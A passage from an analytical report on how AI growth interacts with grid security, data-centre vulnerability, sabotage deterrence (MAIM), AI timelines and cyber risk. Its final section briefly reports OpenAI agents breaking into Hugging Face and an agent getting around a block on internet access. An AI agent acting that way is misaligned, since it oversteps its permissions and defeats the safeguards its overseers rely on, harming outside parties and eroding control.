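Prevention can be much cheaper than a blackout. Centrii, a security company, estimates that an attack on the batteries supporting the Texas grid could affect 30 million people and cause $12–65 billion of damage, and that bringing the batteries up to an industrial security standard would cost $0.8–2.8 billion (both reported by Batteries International). An upgrade that completely prevented the attack would pay for itself if the chance of an attack over the batteries' life was above 1% on the most favourable of these figures, or 23% on the least favourable. Centrii has a commercial interest in a high estimate of the danger.

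In 2019 GAO noted that only some grid facilities had to meet the full set of federal cybersecurity standards. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* advised regulators to evaluate the risk of a coordinated attack on widely separated targets and decide whether more facilities should have to comply. Recovery would also depend on government agencies, which have coordinated poorly even in smaller incidents, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*.

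On 26 August 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment. His order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), warns that hidden remote access could let a foreign country control the equipment and that a trade disruption could cut off supplies. It mentions AI and data centres as reasons the country depends more on reliable electricity, but doesn't claim that AI has been used to attack the grid.

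The order covers power plants, control rooms and transmission lines of 69,000 volts or more, but not local distribution. It lets the energy secretary block a purchase that poses an undue or unacceptable risk if the supplier is tied to a country that is under a US arms embargo or otherwise judged harmful to American security. The secretary can also require owners to isolate or replace equipment they already have, after considering reliability and whether secure replacements are available.

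The order isn't a general ban and takes practical effect only through Energy Department rules, due around 24 December 2026 (Mondaq's *New Restrictions On Foreign-Sourced Power Equipment*). Until then, developers don't know which purchases are safe. A similar order from Trump's first term had little time to work because President Biden paused it and then rescinded it in 2021 (Mondaq's *Trump Issues IEEPA Executive Order Addressing Risks Of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment*).

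The new order names no country, but NDTV Profit's *Trump Declares National Emergency, Bans Use Of Foreign Equipment* notes that Reuters saw it as a move against China. Chinese companies make most of the world's grid batteries and solar inverters, which are among the quickest ways to add power for data centres. Strict rules could therefore make the grid safer but slow its expansion, at least until other manufacturers caught up.

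### When data centres disturb the grid

Data centres can also endanger the grid that supplies them. A large site may depend on one or two substations, and many sites can share the same lines. In 2023 data centres used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity, according to the Electric Power Research Institute. In July 2024, an accidental fault on a transmission line there caused several brief dips in voltage. About 60 data centres switched to backup power at almost the same time, and the grid lost 1,500 MW of demand. Operators had to cut generation quickly, and it took hours for all the data centres to reconnect.

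A sudden loss of demand leaves generators producing too much power, so they speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. At first it rises by

60 × P / (2 × H × S) hertz per second

where P is the lost demand, S is the capacity of the generators then running, and H is how many seconds they could supply full power from the energy of their spinning parts. If H is four seconds, losing 1.5 GW raises the frequency by about 0.03 hertz per second on a 400 GW grid, and by 0.23 on a 50 GW grid. The smaller grid has much less time to respond. If the frequency goes too high, power plants disconnect to protect themselves, and the surplus can turn into a shortage.

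ERCOT has calculated that the smaller, largely separate Texas grid can safely lose about 2,600 MW of demand at once. Losing three data centres the size of Colossus 2 together would exceed that limit. Data centre owners can reduce the danger by adjusting their equipment to tolerate short voltage dips and by reconnecting to the grid gradually. Without these changes, data centres could make a small fault or a limited attack much more serious.

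### Data centres as targets

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides its data centres in each region into separate groups so that customers' services can keep running if one group fails. The strikes disabled much of two of the three groups in the Emirates. The attacks disrupted cloud services, but there is no sign that they measurably slowed AI development worldwide.

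Short outages have little effect on AI growth. Many data centres have backup generators with fuel for a day or two, and a 1 GW data centre that cost $40 billion and depreciates by $5 billion a year would waste only about $100 million by standing idle for a week. Physical destruction matters more. If an attack destroyed a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and the stock then kept doubling every seven months, recovery would take about a month. Recovery from losing half would take seven months. An attack that stopped chip production in Taiwan would do far more harm, because it would also prevent lost chips from being replaced.

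### Threatening sabotage to restrain a rival

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this vulnerability could keep the peace. A country that expects a rival to build AI far more capable than people has reason to fear that the rival will dominate it or lose control of the AI. It can respond by sabotaging the project. Because data centres are large, visible and dependent on outside power, every major state can threaten sabotage, so each may hold back from seeking sole control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

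In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, a worried state would begin by spying, then use covert cyber attacks to degrade its rival's training runs. If those failed, it could openly attack power supplies or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. They want states to make these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They also want states to build large data centres away from cities.

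The threat has to be very credible if the prize is large. Suppose undisturbed success is worth V to the leading country, a sabotaged project costs it C, and the chance of successful sabotage is s. The leader gains by continuing if

(1 − s)V > sC

or whenever s is less than V/(V + C). If success is worth ten times the cost of failure, a threat deters the leader only if sabotage is more than 91% likely to succeed. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that states could be nearly so sure. Sabotage may miss a hidden data centre, and a model's weights can survive elsewhere as a copy.

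In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that a rival might miss a software breakthrough that needs no new building, or might attack after mistaking ordinary work for a bid for dominance. Nuclear deterrence partly avoids this problem because a state can wait until it has been attacked before it retaliates. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, on uncertain intelligence, at a country that may have nuclear weapons.

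Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information, and that the alternatives are worse. Spies could learn a good deal about a project that employs thousands of people. A leading state that is unsure of its rivals' limits might also be more cautious. These arguments defend MAIM fairly well as a description of how frightened states may behave, but they are weaker evidence that this behaviour would be stable.

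Past sabotage has usually caused only temporary setbacks. The Stuxnet malware destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within roughly a year. By the calculation above, a strike that destroyed half of a country's AI computing power would set it back about seven months if it could still buy chips, so a rival seeking a longer delay would have to strike repeatedly or also cut off the chip supply. The threat of attack could slow AI development even if no attack took place, because developers would have to spend money on guards, spare substations and scattered sites instead of computing power.

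## How fast the loops could run together by the early 2030s

The speed of the combined loops depends on when AI can take over the work in them. Forecasters disagree about the date, partly because they are forecasting different capabilities. An AI that can do a programmer's job may be unable to run a marketing department, and one that can do every desk job would still need a capable robot to replace a power transformer.

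### When the needed AI might exist

The newest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but is very unsure of that share.

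Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The measured tasks also have results that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people still control the research and use AI mostly as an assistant.

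The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecast dates within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, the chance of this much acceleration by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. The group also estimated then that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*. It now puts AI's contribution five months ahead of that scenario. The forecasts could easily change again, given how much they changed in three months.

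How fast the loops could run depends heavily on how soon AI can judge which experiments are worth running. *2027*, a personal blog post by The Random Archivist, reports that performance on one test of this skill recently doubled about every three months by one measure and about every 15 months by a stricter one. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

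The experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expect much slower progress. They answered in April and May, before METR's report. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI could complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

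In late October 2026, the forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was November 2030. A year earlier, it was June 2033. The criteria include robotics and a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose the machine. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the robotics requirement could make meeting the definition harder than doing remote jobs. But the criteria don't test long projects, so a system could also meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

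| Forecaster | What the AI must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated programmer: a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code | One member: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would choose it over the best human research team working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
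| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, for at most five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | A set of tests that includes conversation and robotics | November 2030, range March 2028 to October 2036 |

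The November forecasts supersede the August forecast for the automated programmer, because an AI that replaces a whole research team must also be able to write the team's code. None of the five gives a date for full automation. Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher, expects AI as good as the best experts in almost every field by the end of 2027. But he thinks replacing physical labour would first require better robots, and then billions of them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*.

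### Three cases

Three illustrative cases, all running from January 2027 to January 2033, give a sense of what these differences mean for the United States.

In the tool case, AI helps people in most jobs but rarely replaces them. Output grows by 2.7% a year, which is the usual 2% plus the 0.7 percentage points that Aghion and Bunel expect. Electricity use by data centres grows by 15% a year until 2030, as the IEA projects for the world, and then more slowly.

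In the desk-work case, AI takes over most office jobs in January 2030 but robots remain limited. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free computer work would eventually make the economy 50% larger. If companies and workers take ten years to achieve that gain, growth rises to about 6% a year. This is close to the 7.4% that Metaculus forecasters expect for the world economy five years after general AI, although only 35 people answered that question. Data centres can outbid other customers for equipment, so their electricity use keeps growing by 15% a year. AI also shortens every grid connection by a year, so utilities can open seven years' worth of new plants in six.

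In the full-automation case, AI and robots can do all the work from January 2030. Binder's transition model, assuming a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, has electricity output doubling around April 2034 and again in the second half of 2036. If growth speeds up smoothly over this period, electricity output will have risen by about half by January 2033. The estimates below assume that total output rises at the same rate.

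| January 2033, compared with January 2027 | Tool case | Desk-work case | Full-automation case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output | 1.2 times | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Electricity used by data centres | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.3, or 4.6 if they double their share of supply after 2030 |
| Generating capacity | 1.2–1.4 | 1.3–1.5 | 1.7–1.8 |
| Weapons stock | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Longest cyber task AI can do | About three months of an expert's work | All of a professional hacker's computer work | The same |

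The capacity figures start from about 1,300 GW and add 53–86 GW a year before any acceleration. American developers completed 53 GW in 2025 and planned 86 GW for 2026. The figures don't subtract plant closures. Much of the new capacity is solar, so electricity supply would grow less than capacity in the tool and desk-work cases.

The weapons stock is the same in every case because the calculation allows three years between ordering a weapon and receiving it. Weapons the government orders with the extra output of 2030 arrive after January 2033. Even if every weapon arrived on the day of the order, the stock in the full-automation case would be only about 1.2 times its starting level. A government that doubled its military budget share in January 2027 would have 1.4 times as many weapons, even in the tool case. Cheap drones are an exception to the three-year delay, since factories can deliver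 them within months.

The cyber estimate for the tool case is deliberately cautious. AISI last estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If it doubled only once a year, and models could complete eight-hour tasks in January 2027, they could complete tasks of about 500 hours six years later.

The full-automation case tests how fast industry could respond and is not a prediction for 2030, when robot makers will probably still be producing far too few humanoids to replace the world's manual workers.

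### Halving one delay at a time

The timeline for a new gas plant helps show which delay matters most. Suppose AI takes over desk work in January 2030 and a developer then decides to build a plant. The developer waits two years for grid studies, orders a turbine, waits four more years for delivery and takes a year to install it. The plant opens in January 2037, seven years after the decision and ten years after the case begins.

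| Delay halved | Plant opens | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | January 2037 | – |
| Arrival of the AI, three years | July 2035 | 18 months |
| Grid studies, two years | January 2036 | 12 months |
| Turbine delivery, four years | January 2035 | 24 months |
| Installation, one year | July 2036 | 6 months |

Turbine delivery has the most effect on when the plant opens, and AI that does only desk work can't speed it up much. Such AI could cut the time needed for grid studies to almost nothing, but the plant would still open in early 2035.

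Halving the longest delay also raises growth the most in the two-variable loop, because growth there depends only on the total delay. If both links are strong (a = b = 1), halving a five-year delay raises growth from 39% to 53% a year.

In the full-automation case, the wait for the AI and robots matters much more than construction time. If they arrived in mid-2028 instead of January 2030, electricity would double by October 2032 instead of April 2034. Once industry has the right mix of factories, halving the half-year construction delay would shorten each doubling by only about a month, on a rough calculation from Binder's figures. Halving the delivery time for weapons would raise the weapons stock in January 2033 only from 1.13 to 1.14 times its starting level, because the military budget would have only just begun to grow.

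### Why cyber risk could rise first

A developer can release a new model to millions of customers in a day. If AI able to do a professional hacker's work appeared in January 2030, and open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, almost anyone could run an equally capable model by August. An advanced interceptor ordered that January would arrive between early 2032 and spring 2034. A turbine ordered then would arrive in 2034, and a new transmission line might not open until 2038.

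For several years, attackers could therefore use much better AI against a power grid that had changed little. In the desk-work case, plants that already existed in January 2027 would still make up at least two-thirds of generating capacity in January 2033. Many would have controllers that their owners can't easily update. The grid would also serve more data centres, so an outage would cost more and a sudden loss of demand would be harder to control.

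Defenders would get the new AI too, but it would help them much less where a repair requires new equipment. AI would find the flaw quickly, but the owner would still have to wait for a factory to build the replacement. Utilities can reduce that risk before 2030 by taking old controllers offline and stocking spare transformers, neither of which depends on better AI.

A cyber attack could also affect the slower loops before they sped up. If it stopped a transformer factory for a month, every customer in the queue would wait a month longer unless the factory could catch up. Governments would have to respond with roughly the armed forces they have now, because any weapons funded by economic growth would not have arrived yet.

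The order could also mean that different countries lead in software and in industry. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial one. A country two years behind in software might have time to catch up while the leader was still waiting for factories and power plants to be built.

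### What could slow all three cases

OpenAI has already slowed itself down a little. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September it said it would pause training of its most capable models because an agent had got around a block on internet access. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra. Pauses this long at one company would move the dates in the three cases by weeks or months.

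A joint slowdown could have a much larger effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in September. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Lin thinks AI companies should slow their research to about a quarter of its current pace. If every developer did so from January 2027, and progress slowed in proportion, the AI in the desk-work case would arrive in 2039 instead of 2030. Nobody has agreed to anything close to this, and a developer that refused could take the lead.

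Regulation can slow some links more than others. A limit on training would delay new cyber skills while power companies continued to build plants and install software fixes, giving the grid time to catch up. Public opposition to data centres and power lines, as in Texas, instead slows the construction that the grid needs and does little to stop hackers from using existing models.

A fall in investment would take longer to show, because most of the data centres and power plants due to open in 2028 are already under construction, and their owners would probably finish them even if money ran short in 2027. The shortfall would appear around 2031, when the cancelled turbines would have arrived. By then AI might be good enough to justify the plants, but developers who reordered turbines would have to join the queue again.
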